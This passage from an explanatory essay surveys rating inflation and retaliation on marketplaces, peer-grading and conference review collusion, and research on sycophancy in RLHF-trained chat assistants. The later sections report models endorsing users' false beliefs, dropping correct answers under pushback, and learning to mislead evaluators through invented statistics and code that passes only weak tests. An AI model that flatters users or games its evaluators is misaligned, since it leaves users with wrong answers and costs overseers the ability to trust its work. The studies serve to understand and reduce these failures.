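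The reply answers the objection if the first step works, but Byrnes says he has not worked out in detail how the brain comes to treat someone like Beth as an enemy. In the grid model, the believers play the same role as Alice's anger. They enforce the rule because they want others to obey it, which gives the doubters an example to imitate.

### What the evidence can settle

In the third experiment by Willer and colleagues, observers took criticism of a dissenter as a sign of sincere belief, which supports the second step. The first two experiments fit the idea that people criticise dissenters to win approval, because students who had conformed criticised them mainly in public. But a person with no innate drive for approval would have behaved the same way if they had worked out that a good reputation is useful.

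The experiments with fines are harder to explain by approval alone. Students never learned who had fined them, so those who imposed the fines couldn't win credit for it. Byrnes's theory could plausibly attribute these fines to imagined approval or to anger. But a theory that can explain both public and anonymous punishment is hard to test by observing either.

*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues instead that people could come to find approval rewarding through general learning, without a special mechanism for it. For example, a child might learn to value smiles because smiling adults tend to provide food and comfort. The paper also gives a different account of how enforcement begins. When early humans hunted together, everyone could see if somebody took more than their share, and everyone had a selfish reason to object. Such objections could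 teach people simple norms before there was any tradition of punishing on principle.

Both accounts predict that adults will work for praise, so experiments on adults can't easily tell them apart. Byrnes is more specific about the brain, placing the drive in a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, where some cells would register another person as a friend and others as an enemy, each group inhibiting the other. As far as he knows, nobody has found these cells yet, and he calls this part of the theory speculative.

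## Buyers and sellers who rate each other

The students fined one another anonymously, which made it hard to take revenge on the right person. Until 2007, ratings on the online marketplace eBay were not anonymous. After each sale, the buyer and the seller could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative. The site published each rating immediately, so whoever rated second could respond to the first rating.

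The buyer takes most of the risk by paying before the seller ships the goods, so future customers most need to see the buyer's rating of the seller. But under this system, a buyer who complained could get a bad rating in return.

### Fear of a bad rating in return

Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, analysed about 700,000 eBay sales from seven countries. Buyers and sellers each left a rating about 70% of the time. If they had decided independently, both would have left one in about 49% of sales (0.7 × 0.7), but both did in 64%. Sellers rated 87% of the buyers who had already rated them and 51% of those who hadn't.

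The ratings also suggest retaliation. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did. If the ratings matched only because a bad sale annoyed both people, the correlation would be similar whoever rated first. Sellers who gave a negative rating after the buyer had rated them did so sooner if the buyer's rating was negative, with a median delay of 0.8 days, compared with 3 days if it was positive.

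Retaliation mattered to buyers because most of them also sold things, and eBay combined the ratings from both roles into one score. A seller who retaliated could also offer to withdraw the negative rating if the buyer withdrew the complaint, because eBay removed ratings when both parties agreed.

Many dissatisfied buyers seem to have kept quiet. Of the 743,000 rated users in one sample, 67% had no negative ratings. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate by Chrysanthos Dellarocas and Charles Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of eBay sales, though this depends on assumptions about why people stay silent. Retaliation occurred in less than 1.2% of the sales that both sides rated. This figure understates the effect of the threat, because a threat that keeps buyers quiet rarely has to be carried out.

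Trading ratings also helped by encouraging buyers to report sales that had gone well, since sellers often promised a good rating in return for one. A redesign that removed all reciprocity might lose those reports.

### Two redesigns

Bolton and colleagues advised eBay on its rating system and compared two changes. The first made ratings blind, so neither party saw the other's until both had rated or the deadline had passed. The second kept the existing ratings and added detailed seller ratings, which only buyers could give and sellers could not see individually.

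They tested both with 192 students over 60 rounds. In each round, three buyers bid for an item, and the winner paid before the seller chose the item's quality, from 0 to 100%. Each percentage point of quality cost the seller 1 unit of money and gave the buyer between 1 and 3 units. Buyers could not cheat, so a seller's negative rating could only be retaliation.

| | Original system | Blind ratings | Detailed seller ratings |
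|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left a rating | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who left a rating | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a score of 10 | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Increase in efficiency | – | 16% (p = 0.32) | 27% (p = 0.027) |

Efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the players achieved, was 47% under the original system. It doesn't depend on the ratings players gave, so the improvement with detailed ratings was real cooperation. Buyers under all three systems praised perfect goods and condemned terrible ones. With the redesigns, they rated the goods in between more harshly, and sellers' scores became a better guide to quality.

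eBay introduced detailed ratings in spring 2007, showing sellers only their averages and only after ten ratings. About 15% of the buyers who gave the lowest detailed rating still gave the seller a positive public one. This protected them well. Sellers gave these buyers a negative rating in 0.4% of cases, compared with 47% when the buyer's public rating was negative. Sellers with good detailed ratings also became more likely to sell their goods than before, and those with poor ones less likely, although eBay kept the figures confidential.

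### Revealing both reviews at once

Airbnb, the home-rental site, had a similar problem before 2014. It published each review on submission, so the second reviewer could reward or punish the first (Boston University, *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews*). In *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2018) tested hiding reviews temporarily in a large experiment on the site. For one group of users, Airbnb hid both reviews until guest and host had both submitted theirs or two weeks had passed since checkout. For the other group, it continued to publish each review immediately.

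In *Tit for Tat?*, Holtz and Fradkin (2020) found that with hidden reviews, guests were 12% more likely to write something negative and hosts 17% more likely. Guests also gave 31% fewer one-star ratings, which the researchers attribute to less retaliation against critical hosts. Both sides wrote more reviews, partly because they were curious to read what the other had written.

Yet the average rating from guests fell by only 0.25%, or about a hundredth of a star. Fradkin and colleagues also found no reduction in adverse selection, the problem of poor hosts or guests staying in the market because others can't identify them. Hiding the reviews made people somewhat more candid, but ratings stayed very high, so fear of retaliation could not be the only reason.

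### Ratings that rise faster than quality

In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a marketplace where employers hire freelancers for tasks such as programming and data entry. Holtz and Fradkin identify it as Upwork. The site already hid ratings until both sides had submitted theirs or 14 days had passed. Even so, employers' average rating of workers rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85%. Ratings also rose over time in four other marketplaces, including one for home rentals.

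Ratings might have risen because workers improved or because the site got better at matching them with employers. To find out whether the work had improved or employers had lowered their standards, Filippas and colleagues compared star ratings with other signs of how satisfied employers were.

One of the ratings was private. The site collected it for its own use and promised not to show it to workers or other employers. Over nine months, private ratings fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose slightly. Among employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28% had publicly given more than four stars. Employers almost never praised a worker in private and criticised them in public.

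The private ratings covered only a short period, so the researchers also used the written comments. They trained a program on early comments to predict how many stars went with a given text, then applied it to later ones. Between 2006 and 2016, the actual average rose from 3.96 to 4.86, but the average predicted from the comments rose only to 4.25. The share of the increase that the comments don't explain is

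(4.86 − 4.25) / (4.86 − 3.96) = 68%

This is probably an underestimate, because employers' language may have become more generous too. Ratings accompanying identical phrases also rose. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Ratings rose among first-time employers and first-time workers as well, so the increase didn't come only from people gaining experience on the site.

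Filippas and colleagues explain the inflation by the harm that a bad rating does. It reduces the worker's future pay, and the employer feels part of that loss through guilt, complaints or lost goodwill. In their model, an employer whose worker did badly will give a good rating anyway if

c × Δw ≥ b

Here Δw is the pay the worker would lose from a bad rating, c is the fraction of that loss the employer feels, and b is what telling the truth is worth to the employer. If the worker would lose $100 and the employer feels 5% of that loss, the employer will lie unless telling the truth is worth more than $5 to them.

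As average ratings rise, the same number of stars does a worker more harm. In early 2007, four stars was better than average. By 2016 it was well below average and could put off future employers, so someone who would once have given an adequate worker four stars now had a reason to give five. Ordinary people adjusted to one another's standards without optimising hard, and within a decade they had stopped using most of the scale.

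The formal model captures only part of this process. It has two ratings, good and bad, and when more employers lie, a good rating becomes less informative and so less valuable. Suppose half of all workers are good and succeed at 80% of jobs, while the rest succeed at 20%. If every employer is honest, a bad rating lowers a worker's pay by 36% of the value of a successful job. As the share of honest employers falls toward zero, the loss shrinks to 18%. The smaller loss slows the inflation, as in the real data, but the model would need more than two ratings to produce a spiral in which a given score becomes more and more harmful.

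In March 2015, the site began to publish each worker's average private rating, updating it only after five new ratings so that workers could not tell who had given which. Private ratings started to rise immediately, while the tone of the written comments changed little. The gap between the actual ratings and those predicted from the comments grew by 0.13 points on a ten-point scale. The effect is small, but fear of retaliation doesn't easily explain it, because the ratings were still practically anonymous. Filippas and colleagues conclude that many employers did not want to damage a worker's prospects. They acknowledge that workers may have started telling employers how much the private ratings mattered.

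### When harshness pays

Raters can also have a reason to be too harsh. In *Evaluating Yourself and Your Peers*, Ma, Riener and Xu (2024) studied students who graded each other's contributions to a group project. Each student's mark depended partly on the ratio of their average grade to the highest average in the group. A student with an average of 9 in a group where the highest was 10 had a ratio of 0.9.

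Ma and colleagues first consider students who care only about their own marks. If they also grade themselves, they can all give everyone 10. Each then has a ratio of 1, the highest possible, so nobody can gain by doing anything else. If they cannot grade themselves, a student can improve their ratio only by lowering the group's highest average, so everyone marks the others down. In both cases, the grades do not show who did the work.

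The full analysis is less clear, because either rule allows any outcome in which everyone ends up equal. With self-grading, everyone gets top marks only if the students trust one another. Suppose one student in a group of six gives the others 0. That student's average stays at 10, while everyone else's falls to 50/6 = 8.3, a ratio of 0.83. A second student could have kept a ratio of 1 by doing the same. Under stricter conditions for a stable outcome, the only strategy left is to give oneself 10 and everyone else 0.

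Real students graded each other more generously. Ma and colleagues examined three years of grades from 415 groups at a university in China. The university allowed self-grading in the first two years and banned it in the third. While self-grading was allowed, students gave themselves about 9.8 out of 10 and their groupmates between 9.0 and 9.5. After the ban, students still gave their groupmates 9.3 to 9.5. In 24% to 32% of groups each year, every member received the same total.

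The grades did contain a little information. A student who scored 10 points higher in the exams received about 0.18 points more from the group when self-grading was allowed and 0.26 more when it was banned. Exam results are only a rough guide to who worked on the project, and only one year of students graded under the ban. Either a dislike of lying or agreements between friends could explain why students didn't mark each other down as selfish players would.

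### Strangers who trade reviews

Strangers have less reason than friends to trust each other to return a favour. In *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, Xing and Brian (2026) ask how strangers manage to trade favourable reviews at computer science conferences, where authors often review other people's papers. Reviewers bid for the submissions they want to review, and an algorithm then assigns papers based on these bids and the reviewers' expertise. Some reviewers post publicly on messaging apps and social media to find partners who will bid on their paper and give it a high score in exchange for the same treatment. This collusion harms honest authors and readers who rely on the conference's selection.

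Suppose two strangers make this deal once, and each is assigned the other's paper. An inflated review is worth b to the author who receives it. Writing one takes effort e, and there is a probability d of being caught and losing s. If my partner inflates their review, I get b − e − d × s by keeping the deal and b by breaking it. If my partner reviews honestly, I get −e − d × s by keeping it and 0 by breaking it. Breaking the deal is better in both cases, however valuable publication is, because the review I write has no effect on my own paper. Anyone who foresees this won't bid or look for a partner.

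Since people do post these offers, Xing and Brian argue that something must enforce the deals. Authors always see the reviews of their own papers, so they can tell if an assigned partner kept the bargain. Major conferences have deadlines every two or three months, which gives partners a reason to stay on good terms. And members of the recruitment groups can name anyone who cheats. The same kind of reputation that supports helping among strangers can therefore support collusion. Trading reviews is worthwhile if the chance that the partnership lasts until the next deadline, adjusted for impatience, is at least

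(e + d × s)/b + k/(ρ × b)

where k is the value of the bid a reviewer gives up and ρ is the probability that a bid leads to the assignment. With b = 10, e = 4, d × s = 1, k = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.6. If a language model writes the review and effort falls to 0.8, the threshold drops to 0.28, so much less stable partnerships can survive. In a simulation with 20,000 agents, the share who could sustain collusion rose from 68% with handwritten reviews to 92% with machine help. It reached 95% when the paper's own authors drafted the review.

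Xing and Brian also simulated a conference with 6,000 submissions. A two-person deal raised a paper's chance of acceptance by 3.2 percentage points. Collusion displaced 70 honest papers but changed the average quality of accepted papers by only 0.002, so organisers who looked at overall quality would not notice it. None of the detection methods they tried worked well, and the best scored 0.322 on a scale where 1 means catching every colluder and accusing nobody else. These figures come from simulations because conferences don't publish their bids and assignments, and the recruitment posts don't show how common the practice is.

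### What the remedies achieved

Bolton and colleagues also looked at blind ratings on other sites. When RentACoder, a marketplace for programmers, introduced them in 2005, the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21. Programmers received fewer ratings, but average ratings did not change significantly. On MercadoLivre in Brazil, which also used blind ratings, 19% of buyers' ratings were negative, neutral or later withdrawn, compared with 1.4% on eBay in the United States. Some of that difference may reflect local trading conditions.

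One-way ratings remove the threat of a bad rating in return, but people may leave fewer of them. Buyers left ratings after about 41% of purchases on Amazon's German site, where in practice only buyers rate, compared with roughly 70% on eBay. eBay eventually stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. According to Filippas and colleagues, a 2016 study found that the change made ratings more informative and buyers more satisfied.

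Paying for reviews can bring in people who would not otherwise write one. Airbnb offered a $25 coupon to guests who had not yet written a review, regardless of what they wrote. 70% more of them wrote one, and the share of five-star ratings fell by eight percentage points. Economists have also proposed scoring rules that pay judges for informative agreement, but Bolton and colleagues note that an early version did not address reciprocity.

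Private ratings on the freelance site were more candid, but future employers could not use them. Once the site published their averages, the private ratings began to inflate too. Reviewers who trade favours pose a different problem, because an author can see whether a promised review arrived even if it is anonymous.

For this case, Xing and Brian favour adding randomness to the assignment of papers. This makes bids less likely to succeed and makes it harder for colluders to detect cheating by their partners. If a bid succeeds half the time, a partner who bids faithfully will miss the assignment three times in a row only 12.5% of the time, so three misses look suspicious. If it succeeds 10% of the time, a faithful partner will miss three in a row 73% of the time, and colluders can no longer tell a cheat from an unlucky partner. Earlier research found that randomised assignment made the match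 between papers and reviewers 5% to 15% worse.

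## Chat assistants trained on human raters' preferences

Unlike a buyer on the old eBay, a manager who assesses an employee has little reason to fear a bad rating in return. But the employee may know what the manager wants to hear. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) showed that when firms base pay on a supervisor's subjective judgement, workers have an incentive to conform to the supervisor's opinion.

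Suppose a worker has to find out whether a product will sell, and gets a bonus if the report matches the manager's impression, which is right 70% of the time. A worker who investigates finds the right answer 90% of the time, and so matches the manager 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). Tossing a coin would match only 50% of the time, so the bonus encourages the worker to investigate. But a worker who can guess the manager's opinion from a few remarks with 80% accuracy earns more by reporting that guess. The manager then gets a report that is right 62% of the time instead of 90%.

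Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can get workers both to make an effort and to report truthfully. Companies that train chat assistants on people's preferences can't drop the incentive, because the assistant would have nothing to learn from.

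### From comparisons to a trained assistant

Companies usually build a chat assistant in stages. Pretraining teaches a neural network to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. In supervised fine-tuning, the network learns to imitate example answers to instructions. Preference training then makes use of judgements about which answers are better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

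1. Raters, often crowd workers, compare answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, r.
3. The assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

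probability that raters prefer answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

When the reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that a rater will prefer the first. If the first scores 1 point higher, the chance is 73%. Training uses a reward model because people can't read every answer the assistant produces. The assistant therefore learns from a prediction of approval, which includes whatever biases the raters had.

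In the third step, developers also penalise the assistant for moving too far from the model it started as. Training maximises

average reward − (1/β) × (divergence from the starting model)

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler measure that Jaques and colleagues used for influence. β is the optimisation pressure. The larger it is, the more reward matters relative to staying close to the starting model.

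Developers can also apply pressure without further training. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers and the user sees the one with the highest score, so a larger N applies more pressure.

### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human raters' preferences makes a model more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies something false, and measure sycophancy as the share of the model's answers that endorse the error.

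The policy that best satisfies the training objective has an exact formula:

new probability of an answer = (old probability) × e^(β × r) / Z

Z is the average of e^(β × r) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new average of A is therefore the old average of A × e^(β × r), divided by Z. Subtracting the old average of A gives the main theorem:

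change in sycophancy = Cov(A, e^(β × r)) / Z

The covariance is positive if endorsing answers tend to have larger weights e^(β × r) than other answers. Training therefore increases sycophancy exactly when endorsing answers are over-represented among the starting model's high-scoring answers.

Because A is either 0 or 1, the formula can also be written in terms of shares. If p is the share of endorsing answers at the start, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of endorsing and correcting answers, then

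new share = p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

Suppose 30% of a model's answers endorse the user's error, and endorsing it adds a fixed amount to an answer's reward. The result then depends only on the pressure multiplied by that amount. The table also includes a model that is more confident in the correct facts and endorses the error in only 1% of its answers.

| Pressure × reward advantage of endorsing | New share, starting from 30% | New share, starting from 1% |
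|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5% | 0.1% |
| −1 | 14% | 0.4% |
| 0 | 30% | 1% |
| 1 | 54% | 3% |
| 2 | 76% | 7% |
| 5 | 98% | 60% |

Best-of-N sampling can have just as large an effect. If every endorsing answer outscores every correcting one, a user who gets the highest-scoring of four answers will see a correction only if all four are corrections. This happens 0.7⁴ = 24% of the time, so the user again sees an endorsement 76% of the time.

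Shapira and colleagues point out that a model which is confident regardless of the user's opinion is largely protected, because the change in sycophancy is proportional to p × (1 − p). That product is 0.21 for the first model and about 0.01 for the second. Enough pressure can still turn an answer that a confident model gave once in a hundred times into its usual one, as the last row shows.

When pressure is weak, the direction of the change depends only on the mean reward gap, which is the average reward of endorsing answers minus that of correcting ones. A few extreme scores can matter more when pressure is strong. Suppose every endorsing answer scores 1, while one correction in twenty scores 5 and the rest score 0. Corrections average only 0.25, so at β = 0.2 the share of endorsing answers rises from 30% to 33%. At β = 1 it falls from 30% to 12%, because training strongly favours the corrections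 that score 5. Likewise, a few endorsing answers with exceptional scores can make the share rise under strong pressure even if corrections score higher on average.

### How raters' bias enters the reward

Optimisation can amplify a reward gap but can't create one, so Shapira and colleagues trace the gap back to the comparisons. The ones that matter are mixed pairs, in which one answer endorses the error and the other corrects it. If P is the probability that a rater prefers the endorsing answer, the raters' bias on a prompt is

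B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs

If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula and the reward model has unlimited data, the mean reward gap provably equals B. For example, if raters prefer the endorsing answer 60% of the time in every mixed pair, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. With a pressure of β = 5, β times the gap is about 2, so a model that endorsed the error 30% of the time before training does so 76% of the time afterward. If raters instead prefer the correction 60% of the time, the same training reduces the rate from 30% to 5%.

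Endorsing answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward. Suppose nine out of ten endorsing answers win 60% of their comparisons, but the tenth endorses something dangerous and wins only 1%. Endorsing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but B is −0.09 because a 1% win rate implies a very low reward for the tenth answer.

Real preferences don't fit the formula perfectly, so B has to exceed a margin of error to guarantee that the reward favours endorsement. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model's predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, the margin is 0.22, so a bias of 0.41 is still enough.

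Raters might favour an answer that endorses a user's misconception because it seems kinder, or because they share the misconception. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the second reason matters most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person holds the belief. They predict that such ratings will produce more sycophantic models than ratings by independent workers, but they haven't tested this. Users' thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI used in a 2025 update to GPT-4o, come from the people who wrote the prompts.

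### A penalty for agreeing

The same analysis gives a way to stop training from increasing sycophancy. The developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief:

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if this is negative

In the example with a constant advantage, λ equals that advantage, so the penalty cancels it and the share of endorsements stays at 30%. Training can still teach the model to prefer a clear correction to a muddled one, because the penalty doesn't affect how corrections rank against each other. Shapira and colleagues prove that among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, the resulting policy is the closest to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced.

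The penalty leaves the model as sycophantic as it was before preference training, so reducing sycophancy further would take a larger penalty. Developers also need a detector that can recognise when a user is wrong and when the model agrees with the error. This is difficult if the user only hints at a belief or the model only hints at agreement, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

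Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, but the developer can use a single penalty for all of them. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with either kind of penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward. This reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

### How common are reward gaps?

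To find out how often real reward models favour endorsement, Shapira and colleagues used prompts from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). In some, the user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question. In others, the user replies to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers had language models write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. They then scored all 128 with public reward models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters.

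On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the reward models gave a higher average score to answers that went along with the user than to factual answers. The proportion was similar for all three models, although the largest was more than ten times the size of the smallest. It was slightly higher when the user challenged an answer than when the user suggested one.

Next, the researchers tested whether these gaps predicted what optimisation would do to a different model. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N sampling. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. The same model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

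The size of the gaps is less certain. The researchers produced the two sets of answers by giving the models different instructions, one of which was to support the user and never mention that the user might be wrong. Answers written under that instruction may have been more assertive or encouraging, and reward models may score that style higher whether or not the answer agrees with anyone. Commercial reward models are also often much larger than the ones in this experiment.

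### What raters prefer

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When a user asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA 2 fell by up to 27%, even though the user added "but I'm really not sure". The assistants also gave warmer feedback on poems and arguments when users said they liked them or had written them. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes another early test, in which asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks.

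To see whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train its assistants. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers in terms of 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer the rater had chosen. The model was right 71% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of a rater's choice. But the raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

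The researchers then tested Claude 2's reward model directly on 266 common misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time.

Crowd workers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They had not written the prompts, so they had no opinion of their own to defend, but they weren't allowed to look anything up and had trouble telling which answer was true. More ratings of the same kind would not necessarily solve this, because the additional raters would know no more than the first ones.

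Raters' preferences sometimes favoured sycophancy and sometimes discouraged it, and optimising for them had mixed effects. Best-of-N sampling with Claude 2's reward model made one model less likely to adopt users' wrong answers or repeat their mistakes. During Claude 2's own reinforcement learning, biased feedback and repetition of users' mistakes both increased. In the hardest test, the researchers told a model to be sycophantic and used the reward model to pick the best of 4,096 answers. The chosen answer endorsed the user's misconception about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% when truthful answers were always preferred.

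### Wrong answers that look right

An assistant can also win approval for a wrong answer by making the error harder to find. This is approval seeking, but it differs from flattery because the answer need not agree with the rater's beliefs. Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this behaviour in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by comparing people's judgements of a model's work before and after training.

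In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. The researchers could check the results of both tasks against known answers. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, so they had no incentive to approve bad work.

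For the reading task, the team tried one reward model based on careful human ratings of similar arguments and another based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. There were too few human ratings for programming, so the team rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests available. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

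| Task and reward | Increase in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong work approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct work barely changed. The evaluators had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

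Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. In one case it made up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. The untrained version sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easy to spot. Trained models also wrote more tangled programs, so evaluators gave up reading the code and relied on their own tests. One such program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

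When Wen and colleagues used actual correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the reward, not reinforcement learning itself. These were small models from 2023, and the programming reward was a deliberately crude substitute for a human evaluator. But its correlation with an evaluator's verdict was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two evaluators' verdicts.

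### Sycophancy before preference training

Evidence conflicts on whether models are sycophantic before preference training. Substantial sycophancy at that stage would suggest that raters' approval is not the main cause. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues ran one of the first large studies of the subject. Their test gives the model a short biography of a user with a stated opinion, then asks which of two positions the model supports. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that large pretrained models in the 2022 study already agreed with the user, and that RLHF neither increased nor reduced this. But when a blogger ran part of the test on OpenAI's base models in 2023, they were only very slightly sycophantic or not at all.

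In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) repeated the opinion test and two others on three families of open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. On the opinion test, a score of 50% is neutral. The pushback test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question as a user's objections become more forceful. The social test measures how often a model flatters people who ask for advice, for example by validating their behaviour or accepting a doubtful premise.

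| Test | Model | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
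| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest increase after fine-tuning was 11.7 points, for OLMo 3 on the opinion test. It came during a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify. That reward didn't depend on anyone's approval, so approval can't be the only cause of sycophancy.

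Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of the sycophancy in the training data. They found a pattern of activity inside each network that made its answers more sycophantic when they strengthened it, although the effect was weak in OLMo 3. They then measured how strongly each set of training examples produced this pattern. Fine-tuning examples produced it about as strongly as preference examples in two of the three model families. There were also 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples.

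The older explanation may still be partly right. In the preference data, the chosen answers produced the pattern more strongly than the rejected ones in all three families, so the comparisons did favor sycophancy. Frontier models that had already gone through preference training also wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so a small model that imitates them may pick up habits that originally came from raters. Yang and colleagues could not check this because the companies don't publish their training data.

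### Two kinds of giving way

Yao and colleagues argue that earlier studies disagreed partly because they measured different behaviours. They tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to final releases, on multiple-choice questions. Sometimes a wrong suggestion came before the question, and sometimes the user objected after the model had answered.

For the first type, they separated how firmly a model held its answer from how far the suggestion moved it. A model's lead is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability of its own answer and that of the suggested one. The push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces this lead, and the model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. If the push is 1, a model that gives its own answer a probability of 90% and the suggested one 5% has a lead of 2.9 and keeps its answer. A model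 that gives them 50% and 30% has a lead of only 0.5 and switches.

Base models already gave weight to such suggestions, and a professor's claim moved them further than a claim from a stranger who was usually wrong. Fine-tuning and preference training mostly preserved this ranking, but made the lead of the model's preferred answer 2 to 20 times larger without a matching gain in accuracy. Trained models therefore switched answers less often, even though the suggestions moved them at least as far in most cases. The larger leads would protect a wrong answer from a good correction just as well.

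When the user responded to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, but the final releases abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had given with low confidence and between 6% and 52% of those they had given with the highest confidence. If the user also named an alternative, trained models switched to it on 61–100% of the questions they had got right. The same words placed before the question had changed only 12–52% of their answers. Several models abandoned their most confident answers almost as often as their least confident ones.

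This limits the protection that Shapira and colleagues expect a model's confidence to provide. In their formula, p is the share of answers that endorse the error after the user has spoken. A model can be almost certain of a fact when asked neutrally and still have a high p once someone objects, so optimisation has many erroneous answers to amplify.

Preference training isn't the only reason chat models give way when users object. Tülu 3 gave way most after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then reduced the tendency, whereas in OLMo 2 it grew at each stage. When the user named an alternative, the trained Qwen2.5 model gave up only about a quarter of its firmest answers, fewer than its base model did.

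Yang and colleagues' base models, by contrast, gave way to pushback more often than the trained versions. Differences between the tests could explain this. Yang and colleagues' users argued and cited sources, while those in Yao and colleagues' simplest test gave no reason. Base models are also awkward to test in conversation, and Yao and colleagues left one out because it stopped answering with a letter. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* adds that sycophancy scores can change substantially when a user asks a question instead of asserting something, and that most studies rely on automated judges that nobody has checked against human opinion.

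### Accurate but less popular

Commercial assistants are still sycophantic by default. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions, and with instructions to be objective or sycophantic. They measured how often it agreed with users' opinions about language research, and how accurate it remained when a user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer.

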